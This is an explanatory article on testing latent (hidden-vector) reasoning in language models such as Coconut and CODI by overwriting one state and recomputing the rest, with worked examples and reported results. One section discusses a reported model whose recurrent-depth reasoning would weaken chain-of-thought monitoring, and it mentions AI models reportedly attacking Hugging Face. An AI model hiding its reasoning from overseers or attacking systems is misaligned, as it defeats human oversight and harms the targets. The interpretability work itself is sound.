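# Overwriting one latent reasoning step and recomputing the rest: what the test shows about a model's reasoning

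## Reasoning in hidden vectors, and why researchers intervene on it

In latent reasoning, a language model works through the intermediate steps of a problem in vectors (lists of numbers) instead of written words. Researchers can't read these vectors line by line as they would a written solution. To find out whether a particular step contributes to the answer, they overwrite its vector, let the model recompute everything after it, and compare the new answer with the old one. Interpreting the result requires some knowledge of what these models pass from one step to the next, and by which routes.

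### What passes from one step to the next

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, the model used in many experiments on latent reasoning, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. The vector at any position and layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the hidden state after the last layer to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next position.

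Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones. In each layer, the model computes two further vectors for every position, a key and a value. For a later position, it also computes a query vector and averages the earlier values, weighting each by how well the corresponding key matches the query. The keys and values of earlier positions stay the same when a new token arrives, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Information from an earlier position can reach a later one only through the later position's input vector or through the cache.

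A language model computes each new token with a fixed number of layers, and many problems need more consecutive operations than those layers can perform. A written chain of thought avoids this limit because each intermediate result the model writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass through the layers can build on it.

### Coconut, CODI and looped models

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, changed one thing in this cycle. Their method is Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. Normally the model converts its last-layer hidden state into a token, then converts the token back into an embedding. Coconut leaves out the token and feeds the hidden state straight in as the next input. If the latent phase begins at position $i$, the input at a later position $t$ of that phase is

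$$E_t = [e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{t-1}]$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$ and $h_j$ is the last-layer hidden state at position $j$. Each $h$ in this list is a latent state, and the round of computation that produces it is a latent step. One special token opens the latent phase and another closes it, after which the model writes its answer in ordinary words.

Overwriting $h_j$ changes the input to the next position, but not the keys and values already cached at position $j$. The layers computed these while producing $h_j$, and later steps can still read them.

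Hao and colleagues train Coconut in stages. The model first learns from full written solutions. At stage $k$, $k \times c$ latent states replace the first $k$ written steps. For arithmetic problems, they set $c$ to two and ran three such stages, then a last one that removed any remaining written steps, which gives six latent states. The training loss covers only the text after the latent states, so it rewards states that help predict that text but does not require a state to encode the step it replaced. The stages are essential, since a model trained on the final format from the start scored 14.4% on arithmetic, slightly worse than a model with no intermediate steps.

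CODI (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also feeds the last hidden state back in and uses six latent states, but it learns them by distillation, which trains one model to match another's outputs or internal states. In CODI, a single network is both teacher and student. The teacher writes out the reasoning and the answer, while the student produces six latent states and then the answer. The training objective is a weighted sum of the teacher's error in predicting the written reasoning and the answer, the student's error in predicting the answer, and the distance between their hidden states. The distance term pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's in every layer, but only at the colon in "The answer is:". Removing this term lowered accuracy from 43.7% to 24.5%. Nothing in the objective ties the third latent state to the third written step, so the model would have learned any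 such correspondence without being directly trained to. CODI also passes each hidden state through a small extra network before feeding it back, so a description of an overwrite has to specify whether it replaced the vector before or after that network.

Looped models, or recurrent-depth models, add computation by running the same layers repeatedly. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) presents one with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers. Two layers encode the input, a block of four runs repeatedly, and two more turn the result into next-token probabilities. With 32 repetitions, the effective depth is $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers. The block starts from a random vector and receives the encoded input again on every round. The Ouro models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues,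 2025) have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and pass the text through their whole stack of layers four times.

A looped model does its latent reasoning at every token position, before the next token appears, and can still write a chain of thought. Coconut and CODI instead add one position to the sequence for each latent step. A comparison in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) therefore lists Coconut's context use as growing and layer recurrence as using no extra context. Looping can still increase memory use. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that a standard cache stores keys and values for each layer on each loop, so it grows with the number of loops even when the text does not. In an overwrite test, "one latent state" in Coconut means one vector at one position, while the natural counterpart in a looped model is the set of vectors at all positions after a given loop.

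### The test tasks, and what accuracy leaves open

Most of the experiments use four question sets. GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic word problems, with 1,319 in the test set. CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions whose answers depend on intermediate facts that the question does not state. ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues built for Coconut, contains questions that list statements such as "Every terpus is a brimpus", and the task is to determine which of two made-up categories an individual belongs to. This is a graph reachability problem, which means finding which of two nodes can be reached from a starting node by following the arrows.

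Latent steps seem to help on such tasks. On GSM8K, GPT-2 trained with Coconut scored 34.1%, compared with 16.5% when trained to answer directly and 42.9% when trained to write out its reasoning. Shen and colleagues report 43.7% for CODI, close to the 44.1% of their own written-reasoning model.

The latent states may not account for all of these gains, because the training differs as well. Hao and colleagues also trained a variant that keeps Coconut's training stages but replaces each latent state with a learned pause token, so no hidden state is fed back as input. On GSM8K, this variant scored ten points lower than Coconut. On ProsQA, it scored 96.6% to Coconut's 97.0%, which suggests that nearly all of the improvement there came from the training schedule.

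Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, raised a similar complaint about CODI. CODI is trained on written reasoning, but the model it is usually compared with is not. So they trained one network, based on Llama 3.2 1B, to answer GSM8K questions either directly or after six latent steps. It scored 36.7% directly and 41.6% with the latent steps. Shen and colleagues, who used a separately trained direct-answer model of the same size, found a gap of 30.9% to 55.6%. The training runs differ, so the two gaps are not directly comparable, but much of the apparent benefit of latent reasoning in CODI may come from co-training on written reasoning. On MultiArith, an easier arithmetic set, the latent steps still added more than 15 points. Even a clean accuracy gain would not show which of the six steps produced it.

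### Decoding a state does not show that the model uses it

Researchers can decode a latent state with the matrix that turns the last hidden state into token probabilities, even though the model never applies it there in normal use. In one problem from Cywinski and colleagues, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, then each current member recruits 2 additional people. The intermediate results are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. When decoded this way, the third latent state gives a high probability to "8" and the fifth to "16".

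Shen and colleagues had found the same kind of pattern across GSM8K. They decoded the latent states of problems that CODI solved correctly and looked for the reference intermediate results among the top five tokens. The match rate was 97.1% for problems with one intermediate result and 75.0% for problems with three. These figures cover only problems the model got right, so they don't establish that the decoded values show its working. Cywinski and colleagues also examined incorrect answers and found the intermediate values just as visible.

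If an 8 can be decoded from a latent state, later steps might be using it to compute the answer. The state might also carry the 8 as a by-product while the model gets the answer another way, since the 3, the 5 and the 2 all remain in the question and every later position can attend to them. Cywinski and colleagues saw signs of this second possibility, as the model could partly compute both the intermediate results and the answer from the question alone. They call the decoding evidence "suggestive but not causal". Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) gave further reason for caution in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, where they recovered similar patterns from control models that lack the latent mechanism supposed to explain them.

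An intervention can at least partly distinguish between the two explanations. Cywinski and colleagues overwrote the third or fifth latent state with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy dropped noticeably when those problems had different intermediate values, but did not change when they had the same values. Decoding could not have revealed this difference, because it doesn't change what the model computes next.

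### Structural causal models and the do-operator

The vocabulary for this kind of experiment comes from causal inference. A structural causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes and, where chance plays a part, a noise term.

Take two variables, the temperature $C$ of a room and the reading $R$ of a thermometer on its wall. Let $C$ be 15 or 25 degrees with equal probability, and let the equation for the reading be $R := C$. Someone who sees the thermometer at 25 can be sure that the room is at 25. Someone who forces the needle to 25 has done nothing to the room, which is still at 15 half the time. The do-operator marks the difference between seeing and forcing:

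$$P(C = 25 \mid R = 25) = 1, \qquad P(C = 25 \mid do(R = 25)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

To compute $do(R = 25)$, we replace the equation for $R$ with the constant 25, leave the other equation alone and recompute. The same operation on the room, $do(C = 25)$, does change $R$. Because the two numbers always agree, observation alone can't show which one drives the other.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, describe latent reasoning in these terms. For a question $x$ and $T$ latent steps they write

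$$H_t = f_t(H_{<t}, x, \epsilon_t), \qquad Y = g(H_{1:T}, x, \epsilon_y)$$

where $H_t$ is the latent state at step $t$, $H_{<t}$ stands for all the states before it, $Y$ is the answer and the $\epsilon$ terms are noise. The intervention $do(h_t \leftarrow \tilde{h}_t)$ overwrites one state and computes the later ones again with the same functions. Decoding an 8 from a latent state is like reading the thermometer. Overwriting the state is like forcing the needle, and the experimenter then checks whether the answer moves.

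The network's code and weights are the equations, so anyone with the weights can carry out the intervention exactly. In medicine or economics, a researcher has to guess at the equations and can rarely force a variable to a value. Some modelling choices still remain. Li and colleagues treat the whole vector at a step as a single variable, so their test cannot show which part of the vector matters. An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, because the question $x$ appears in the formula for $Y$ as well as in the formula for every $H_t$, and can therefore affect the answer without going through the overwritten state.

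### Why the question has become practical

Until recently this mainly concerned people who study small research models. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model, recurrent depth (the looping described above), would make the model reveal less of its thinking. Developers currently rely on written chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. In Kahn's (2026) *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading these chains was one of the few ways investigators could work out how OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face that July.

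OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) takes this to mean that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning, and notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. If the figure is right, Astra is far from a model that reasons entirely in vectors. But the figure is only a ratio, and doesn't show how many times the model loops or what the loops compute. A week later, after the model's release, Raschka (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

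The published overwrite experiments used open models much smaller than Astra. Li and colleagues used GPT-2, a Llama model with one billion parameters and a Qwen model with four billion, all trained with Coconut or CODI. Those models pass a vector from one position to the next, whereas Astra reportedly loops through its layers within a position. A result about the third latent state of a CODI model therefore has no direct counterpart in Astra, regardless of size.

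## Running the test: overwrite one state, recompute the later ones

The test compares two runs of the same model on the same question. In the baseline run, the experimenter records each latent state as the model produces it and changes nothing. In the intervened run, the experimenter overwrites one state and the model recomputes the later ones. Li and colleagues presented their version of the procedure at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

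### The procedure

For a question $x$ and a model with $T$ latent states, testing state $t$ takes five operations:

1. Run the model on $x$ and record the states $h_1, \dots, h_T$ and the answer $y$.
2. Start a second run and keep the states before $t$ as they were: $\tilde{h}_{<t} = h_{<t}$.
3. Write the replacement value $\tilde{h}_t$ where $h_t$ would have gone.
4. Compute each later state afresh, in order, for every $t' > t$:

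$$\tilde{h}_{t'} = f_{t'}(\tilde{h}_{<t'}, x, \tilde{\epsilon}_{t'})$$

5. Decode the new answer from the new states:

$$\tilde{y} = g(\tilde{h}_{1:T}, x, \tilde{\epsilon}_y)$$

The intervened run uses the same functions $f$ and $g$ as the baseline run, and its noise terms $\tilde{\epsilon}$ use the same random draws, so the two runs do not differ by chance. With $t = 3$ and six states, the first two states stay the same, the third is overwritten, and the model recomputes the fourth, fifth and sixth. The fourth depends on the altered third, and the fifth depends on both the third and the fourth. By the sixth, the change may have grown, shrunk or disappeared.

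Li and colleagues replace the state with zeros by default and count how often the final answer changes. They describe the intervention as modifying a state "while keeping downstream computation unchanged". This means that the two functions stay the same, but the later states change, as the equation in the fourth operation shows. The phrase is easy to misread as saying that the later states keep their old values, which would be a different experiment.

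The Coconut and CODI models that Li and colleagues used all had six latent states. The arithmetic CODI models built on GPT-2 and Llama came from CODI's developers, and Li and colleagues trained the others.

The models' training differed, which affects comparisons between them. For arithmetic, each Coconut model first learned from written solutions and then switched to latent states. GPT-2 trained for 25 epochs (passes through the training data) in each phase, while the two larger models trained for five in the first and ten in the second. Size is therefore only one possible reason if GPT-2 and Qwen react differently to an overwrite. The amount of training data also differed by task, with 385,620 problems for arithmetic and 8,096 for CommonsenseQA. The tests used the original test sets, and the one for CommonsenseQA has 1,221 questions.

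### The test in code

In the pseudocode below, `forward` runs the model over new input and returns the updated key-value cache and the last hidden state at the newest position.

```
run(question, t = none, replacement = none):
    cache, h = forward(question + opening marker, empty cache)
    states = []
    for s = 1 to 6:
        if s == t:
            h = replacement
        append h to states
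        cache, h = forward(h, cache)
    answer = decode(closing marker, cache)
    return states, answer

baseline_states, baseline_answer = run(question)
for t = 1 to 6:
    new_states, new_answer = run(question, t, zeros)
    compare new_answer with baseline_answer
```

The `if` statement is the whole intervention. Recomputing the later states needs no extra code, because the loop already computes each one from the current vector and the cache. To freeze them instead, the experimenter would have to add code that replaces the newly computed vector with `baseline_states[s]` for every `s` greater than `t`.

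Where to overwrite the vector depends on the method. In Coconut, as Hao and colleagues note, the vector has already passed through the model's final normalization layer, which keeps it from growing too large, so the replacement goes in after that layer. In CODI, zeros written before the small extra network generally reach the model as some other fixed vector, because the network adds constants, while zeros written after it remain zeros.

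Testing all six states on the GSM8K test set takes 7,914 intervened runs per model, on top of 1,319 baseline runs. An experimenter can save time by reusing the baseline cache for positions before the overwrite, but has to delete the entries from position $t$ onwards. If they remain, later steps can attend to keys and values that the model computed from the original $h_t$. The experiment then mixes recomputing with freezing, and this error can't be detected from the output.

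After generating the first answer token, Coconut's released code runs the whole list of input vectors through the model again without a cache. An edit made only to the cache is therefore lost from the second answer token on, while a replacement vector stored in the list is kept.

### Total and direct effects in a chain of three states

The difference between recomputing and freezing is easiest to see in a chain small enough to work out by hand. Let the question be the number $x = 2$, and let the model compute

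$$h_1 = x + 1, \qquad h_2 = 2h_1, \qquad h_3 = h_2 + h_1, \qquad y = h_3$$

The baseline states are 3, 6 and 9, so the answer is 9. The third state depends on the first both directly and through $h_2$.

If we set $h_1$ to 0 and recompute the later states, the second state becomes $2 \times 0 = 0$, the third becomes $0 + 0 = 0$, and the answer is 0. If we instead set $h_1$ to 0 but keep $h_2$ at its baseline value of 6, the third state is $6 + 0 = 6$ and the answer is 6.

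The total effect of an overwrite is the change it causes by every route:

$$y[do(h_1 \leftarrow 0)] - y = 0 - 9 = -9$$

The direct effect is the change that remains when specified later states keep their baseline values:

$$y[do(h_1 \leftarrow 0,\; h_2 \leftarrow 6)] - y = 6 - 9 = -3$$

The direct effect depends on which states the experimenter holds fixed, so a report of it is incomplete unless it lists them. If the experimenter also holds $h_3$ at 9, the answer stays at 9 and the direct effect is zero, because $y$ depends only on $h_3$.

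In this chain, subtracting the direct effect from the total effect correctly gives the $-6$ that went through $h_2$, because the rules only add and double. The subtraction can fail when a rule multiplies states. Suppose the third rule were $h_3 = h_2 \times h_1$. The baseline answer would be 18, and setting $h_1$ to 0 would bring it to 0 whether or not $h_2$ stayed at 6. Both effects would be $-18$ and their difference would be 0, even though setting $h_2$ to 0 and leaving $h_1$ alone would also bring the answer to 0. Transformers multiply all the time, for example when attention multiplies weights by values, so the gap between a total and a direct effect is not a reliable measure of what the later states carried.

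Recomputing the later states therefore tests whether the rest of the model's reasoning depends on what state $t$ contains, while freezing them tests whether anything still depends on state $t$ once they have been computed. Neither test is more correct, but their results aren't interchangeable.

### Both versions in trained models

*CODI-Qwen3-8B (answer-only)*, a model description by cds-jb on Hugging Face, reports a frozen test on a larger model than any Li and colleagues used. cds-jb trained an eight-billion-parameter CODI model, recorded its six latent states on each GSM8K test question, edited the recording, and had the model answer from the edited version without recomputing the later states. With the states unedited, the model got 52.0% right. Deleting the third state lowered this to 48.4% and deleting the fourth to 48.6%, while deleting the second made no real difference (52.2%). Replacing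 the third state with the third state from a different problem lowered accuracy to 46.9%, about as much as deleting all six states did (47.0%).

In the frozen test, states four to six come from a run in which the third was intact, so any information they took from it is still available when the model answers. cds-jb expects that a version with recomputation "would likely show larger effects", which seems reasonable but is still a guess. Recomputation spreads the damage to the later steps, but those steps may also repair it, since they can still attend to the question.

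Freezing is also incomplete in a transformer, unlike in the three-state chain, if the software only feeds the recorded vectors back in. Each later position still attends to the altered one, so the later position's keys and values change even though its input doesn't. To hold a later state completely fixed, the experimenter has to hold its keys and values fixed too.

In *Latent CoT curriculum + backtracking (2-arm star)*, Avra98 ran the frozen and recomputed versions of the test on the same models. These small Coconut-style models use 20 latent states to answer reachability questions on two-arm star graphs, where guessing is right about half the time. Training lengthened the latent chain in stages and returned to an earlier stage whenever performance on that stage fell below a threshold. Two of the models differ in whether the training signal travelled back two latent steps or five. A third,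 labelled CSO, completed its training schedule but still answered at about chance.

Avra98 tested each model on 128 graphs. One test replaced earlier states with noise and kept the last state at its baseline value. Another replaced only the last state with one from a different graph.

| Model | Untouched | Noise in earlier states, last state kept | Last state from another graph |
|---|---|---|---|
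| Signal over five steps | 100% | 100% | 51.6% |
| Signal over two steps | 93.0% | 92.2% | 43.0% |
| CSO | 53.1% | 51.6% | 53.1% |

The drop from 93.0% to 92.2% is a difference of one graph. With 128 graphs, guessing could produce a score as low as 43.0%. The two working models' accuracy hardly depended on the other states as long as the last one was intact. In a further test, altering all 19 earlier states and keeping the last didn't change either model's accuracy.

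Avra98 then put noise into one state in the middle of the chain and let the model recompute all the later ones. Accuracy collapsed towards chance. The summary table has no number for this run, so the size of the drop for each position is less clear than the other results.

This is a more extreme version of the pattern in the three-state chain. When the last state is held fixed, the earlier states have almost no direct effect on the answer. But a middle state has a large total effect, because the model uses it to compute the last one. An experimenter who ran only the frozen version could have concluded that 19 of the 20 states were dispensable. Running only the recomputed version would have shown that the middle of the chain matters, but not that nearly all of its influence passes through the final state.

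The model in the CSO row is guessing even without edits, so an edit can't lower its accuracy much. That its accuracy barely changes under any edit is therefore not evidence that its states are robust or unused.

The concentration in the last state may also be specific to these models. In cds-jb's CODI model, deleting the sixth and last state lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, or about 12 questions out of 1,319. The two experiments differ in nearly everything, including the task, training method and model size, so comparing them doesn't show which difference determines where the answer ends up. The star-graph result also depends on noise unlike anything the model encounters in normal use, so some of the collapse could come from the unfamiliar vector and not from losing the information in the original.

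### What the overwrite leaves in place

Overwriting a latent state does not change the keys and values that the model cached while producing it. A six-state Coconut model, for example, takes in the second state at the second latent position and produces the third. If the experimenter replaces the third state with zeros, the model computes both the fourth state and the keys and values at the third position from the altered input, but the keys and values at the second position stay the same.

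The cached keys and values contain much of the work. Each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so in GPT-2, which has 12 layers, the top layer's keys and values already reflect the work of the first 11. Only what the twelfth layer added is missing from the cache. Zeroing the third state therefore removes the final output from the main path but leaves keys and values computed from a nearly finished version in the cache.

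The three-state chain shows how this can affect a result. Suppose that producing $h_1$ also stores a copy, $c_1 = x + 1$, and that the third rule uses the copy: $h_3 = h_2 + c_1$. The baseline answer is still 9. Setting $h_1$ to 0 and recomputing now gives $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = 0 + 3 = 3$, where the original chain gave 0. The experimenter has run the test correctly, but a third of the baseline answer remains because it comes from $c_1$, which the overwrite did not change.

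An example from Shen and colleagues suggests how this could happen in CODI. Walt walks 4 miles on Monday and six times as many on Tuesday, and the problem asks how far he walked on Wednesday if his three-day total is 41 miles. The first vector the model feeds back, produced at the opening marker, already decodes to 24, Tuesday's distance. At several later latent positions, the marker is among the ten positions that receive the most attention. Overwriting the first latent state would remove the 24 from the vector that the model passes on, but would leave the marker's keys and values unchanged. The high attention shows that later positions take some information from the marker, but doesn't prove that the model gets the 24 there.

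This is consistent with Li and colleagues' equations, in which each later state depends on the question and all the earlier states. The keys and values at the second position are determined entirely by the question and the first two states, all of which the intervention keeps. Overwriting the third state cuts its link to its causes, but those causes can still affect later states in other ways. A changed answer is therefore evidence that the model depends on the vector it passes on at step $t$, but an unchanged answer does not show that the computation at that step was unused, because later steps may be getting its results from the cache.

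An experimenter could also wipe the cached keys and values, but they belong to two states at once. At the second latent position, for example, the model processes the second state and produces the third. The lowest layer there holds little more than the second state, and higher layers hold increasingly more of what will become the third. Wiping the keys and values at every layer removes the work behind the third state and also most of what later steps could have read from the second. If the answer then changes, either loss could be responsible. Wiping only the upper layers would narrow down the cause, but the experimenter would have to choose arbitrarily where one state ends and the next begins.

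### The last latent state

When $t = 6$ in a six-state model, there are no later latent states to recompute. Only the answer follows, so the recomputed and frozen versions of the test are the same.

The last state can influence the answer only through the cache. In the code that Shen and colleagues print for CODI, the model first reads the question and the opening marker, which yields one vector. A loop then runs six times, each time feeding in the current vector and producing a new one. After the sixth round, the model receives the closing marker and the cache, but never the newest vector, which is the seventh.

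Coconut works the same way in practice, although the paper's notation can mislead. Hao and colleagues' formula for the inputs after the latent phase lists one more vector than fits between the opening and closing markers. Their released code fills each latent position with the hidden state from the position before it, so the last latent position's output vector goes unused.

This makes the numbering important. Li and colleagues define $h_t$ as the input vector at step $t$, so overwriting the sixth state changes the keys and values at the sixth latent position and can change the answer. An experimenter who instead numbers the vectors by the loop round that produces them will overwrite the unused vector at $t = 6$. The flip rate there will be exactly zero whatever the model has learned, and a chart of the results would seem to show that the last step contributes nothing. Every other result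 will be one position off from theirs.

The unused vector is useful for checking the code. Overwriting it should not change any answer, and neither should overwriting a state with its own baseline value. If either does, the two runs differ in some unintended way. cds-jb used a similar check. Deleting the sixth state is the same edit as keeping only the first five, and separate code for each gave 51.10%.

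## Choosing the replacement value

An overwrite removes one vector and inserts another, and either change can alter the answer. The later steps may have depended on something in the original vector, or the new vector may be off-distribution, unlike any the model produces in normal use, and may break the later steps whether or not the original held anything useful. The main reason to choose the replacement value carefully is to tell these two explanations apart.

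### The options

Let $h_t$ be the original state at step $t$, a vector of $d$ numbers, and let $\epsilon$ be a vector of $d$ independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Replacement value | Formula for $\tilde{h}_t$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | $0$ | Can the model still reach its answer with an empty vector at this step? |
| Global mean | $\mu$, averaged over questions and steps | Does the answer need anything that sets this state apart from the average latent state? |
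| Step mean | $\mu_t$, averaged over questions at step $t$ | Does the answer need anything in the state that varies between questions? |
| Added noise | $h_t + \sigma\epsilon$ | How precisely do later steps need the state? |
| Noise around a mean | $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$ or $\mu_t + \sigma\epsilon$ | Does the result for the mean hold up when the vector also varies at random? |
| Noise of matched length | $\lVert h_t \rVert \, \epsilon / \lVert \epsilon \rVert$ | Does the answer need the state's direction, if the length stays the same? |
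| Donor state | $h_t(x')$, from a run on another question $x'$ | Does the answer need this question's state, or would another question's do? |

Adding noise requires choosing its scale. The vector $\sigma\epsilon$ has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the model's state. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, $d$ is 2,048, so $\sigma = 0.1$ adds a vector of length about 4.5. That is a small change if the model's states have length 50, but if they have length 2, the noise is more than twice as long as the state itself.

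Means are shorter than the states they average, because the parts that differ between questions partly cancel out:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert h - \mu \rVert^2$$

Distance from the original state is a poor guide to how unusual a replacement is for the model. Suppose the mean has length 3 and states typically lie at a distance of 4 from it, so that a typical state has length 5. The mean is then 4 away from the original state, and a vector of zeros is 5 away. A donor state is about $4\sqrt{2} \approx 5.7$ away. Noise of matched length is about $5\sqrt{2} \approx 7.1$ away, because a random direction in a space this large is almost perpendicular to any given vector. The donor state is further from the original than the zeros are, but it is the only one of the four replacements that the model itself produced.

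A donor state can still disrupt the model's computation, because the model receives a vector from one question alongside the text and cached keys and values of another. A donor state also adds information that is wrong for the question being tested, whereas a mean only removes the information specific to that question.

### How an unfamiliar vector can change the answer

The effect of replacing a step with zeros depends on the architecture. Llama and Qwen models rescale each layer's input to a standard length, but a zero vector stays zero. The first layer then computes a query of zeros, which matches every key equally, so attention at that position averages uniformly over all positions so far. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each input, so its first layer never receives zeros.

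Averages can mislead as well. A small network from Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, makes this easy to check by hand. It takes a state of four numbers $(p, q, r, s)$ and computes three units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75p + 0.25q + 0.5s - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\; q - 0.5)$$
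$$u_3 = \max(0,\; p + q - r - s)$$

If the units' contributions add up to more than zero, the network answers A. Otherwise it answers B. In normal use, only four states occur. For $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, the sums are 0.25 and 0.5, so the answer is A. For $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, the sum is 0, so the answer is B.

Replacing one A state with the other leaves the answer at A. Replacing it with the average of the two, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, gives a sum of 0 and flips the answer to B. Replacing it with zeros also flips the answer. An experimenter who used only the average might wrongly conclude that the answer depends on which of the two A states the network received.

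Grant and colleagues use the network to show that an overwrite can produce the predicted answer through computation that the network never normally uses. They take the B state $(0,0,1,0)$ and add the difference between the average A state and the average B state, which is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The answer changes to A, as we would expect if this difference carried the distinction between A and B. But the change comes entirely from $u_3$, which is zero for all four normal states. They call such a route a hidden pathway.

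### Six values on one CODI model

Before using zeros in their main experiments, Li and colleagues compared six replacement values: zeros, the two means, noise added to the state, and noise around each mean. They tested these by overwriting one state at a time in the Llama-based CODI model, on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. Values that changed the state substantially gave similar patterns across steps. Weaker or noisier values usually lowered the flip rates without changing which steps stood out.

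This is reasonable evidence that, at least in this model, the pattern across steps isn't specific to zeros. The size of the flip rate, however, did change with the replacement value. The comparison also didn't include a donor state, so all six values could have produced the same pattern just because one step is more easily disrupted by unfamiliar vectors than the others.

Li and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing zeros. First, zeros involve no random draw and no scale to tune, which makes the test easy to reproduce. Second, zeros apply in the same way to every model, so in their view the strength of the intervention does not depend on the length of a model's states. The second reason is less convincing, since the distance from a state to zero is exactly the length of that state, and GPT-2 and Llama models process zeros differently. This problem is therefore more likely to affect comparisons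 of flip rates between models than comparisons between steps of one model.

Li and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that strong interventions like zeroing "may induce off-manifold distribution shifts", meaning that some of the flips may come from giving the model a vector outside its usual range.

### Zeros against means and noise on ProsQA

In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) found a case where the replacement value determines the conclusion. They trained a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B on ProsQA, the task with made-up categories, and overwrote all six latent states at once. They inserted the new vectors after CODI's small extra network, so zeros reached the model as zeros. They computed the mean vectors by averaging the states at each position over the same sample of questions. The noise vectors were random vectors of matched length, with three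 draws per question.

| Replacement for all six states | Answers changed | Count that gives this figure |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 36.91% | 378 of 1,024 |
| Step means | 0.39% | 4 of 1,024 |
| Noise of matched length | 1.40% | 43 of 3,072 |

The 1,024 runs come from four samples of 256 questions out of a test set of 500, so many questions occur more than once.

Most of the 36.91% of answers that change with zeros must change because of the zeros themselves, not because the question-specific content is lost. Step means and random vectors remove that content too, yet they change very few answers. Step means give every question in a sample the same six vectors, and random vectors also remove what the states have in common, apart from their length. A test that used only zeros would make the latent states seem to matter a great deal, because ProsQA offers two candidate answers and even a model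 that guessed at random would change only about half of its answers.

The latent positions might still help the model answer through the keys and values they store. The result shows only that this model's ProsQA answers depend very little on the particular vectors it passes from step to step.

By the end of training, zeros, means and noise each changed few ProsQA answers in Jin and colleagues' GPT-2 models. That fits the difference in how Llama and GPT-2 handle zeros, but the models also differ in size and training settings, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

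Large effects also occur when the replacement values are states the model produced for another question. Jin and colleagues trained a GPT-2 Coconut model on GSM8K problems with open-ended numerical answers. At the last checkpoint, replacing all its latent states with noise of matched length changed 87.4% of the answers, and replacing them with states from another question changed 93.2%. The model produced each of those donor states itself, so unfamiliar vectors are unlikely to be the main reason for the second result. Wrong content, or a mismatch between the states and the question, is a better explanation.

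On a two-choice version of the same problems, the three simpler values had similar effects. Zeros made 8.1% of a separately trained Coconut model's correct answers wrong, compared with 6.7% for means and 7.8% for noise. So zeros don't always exaggerate the effect of overwriting a step, but an experimenter can't tell whether they do without testing other values.

### The SWITCH interventions

A similar disagreement appears in a larger model. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced SWITCH, a method that trains Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to write most of its reasoning in words and to enter latent mode for short stretches. One special token opens a latent stretch and another closes it. In between, the model takes latent steps as in Coconut, at least four in the main configuration.

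To test whether these steps matter, Yang and colleagues replaced the vector at every latent position with zeros or with a random vector of the same length. In a third condition, they skipped the latent steps and let the model continue writing as if it had never started latent reasoning. They focused on competition mathematics problems where the model, without intervention, had used latent reasoning and answered correctly, so accuracy on this subset starts at 100% by construction.

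| Intervention | Accuracy on the subset | Count if the subset has 21 problems | Accuracy on all problems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 33.3% | 7 | 42% |
| Random vector of the same length | 90.5% | 19 | 72% |
| Latent steps skipped | 81.0% | 17 | 70% |

The paper does not give the size of the subset. The three accuracies match 7, 19 and 17 correct answers out of 21, though a multiple of 21 would also fit. The figures for all problems fit a set of 50, but according to the text, the test ran on MATH-500, which has 500 problems. About 58% of problems triggered latent reasoning at the end of that training run, so 21 correct answers from 50 problems is plausible, but so is 210 from 500.

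If there were 21 problems, random vectors spoiled two answers and skipping spoiled four. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of answers spoiled would be roughly 1–30% for random vectors, 5–42% for skipping and 43–85% for zeros. Zeros would clearly do more damage than random vectors, but random vectors and skipping would differ by only two problems.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the latent step performs "causally important computation, not a generic perturbation". They argue that overwriting the step with zeros destroys the transition that carries the reasoning, while a random vector of the same length preserves what they call local geometry. In their view, the answer depends on the specific hidden state the model produces. They take the larger loss from skipping as a sign that the latent step isn't just redundant text in another form.

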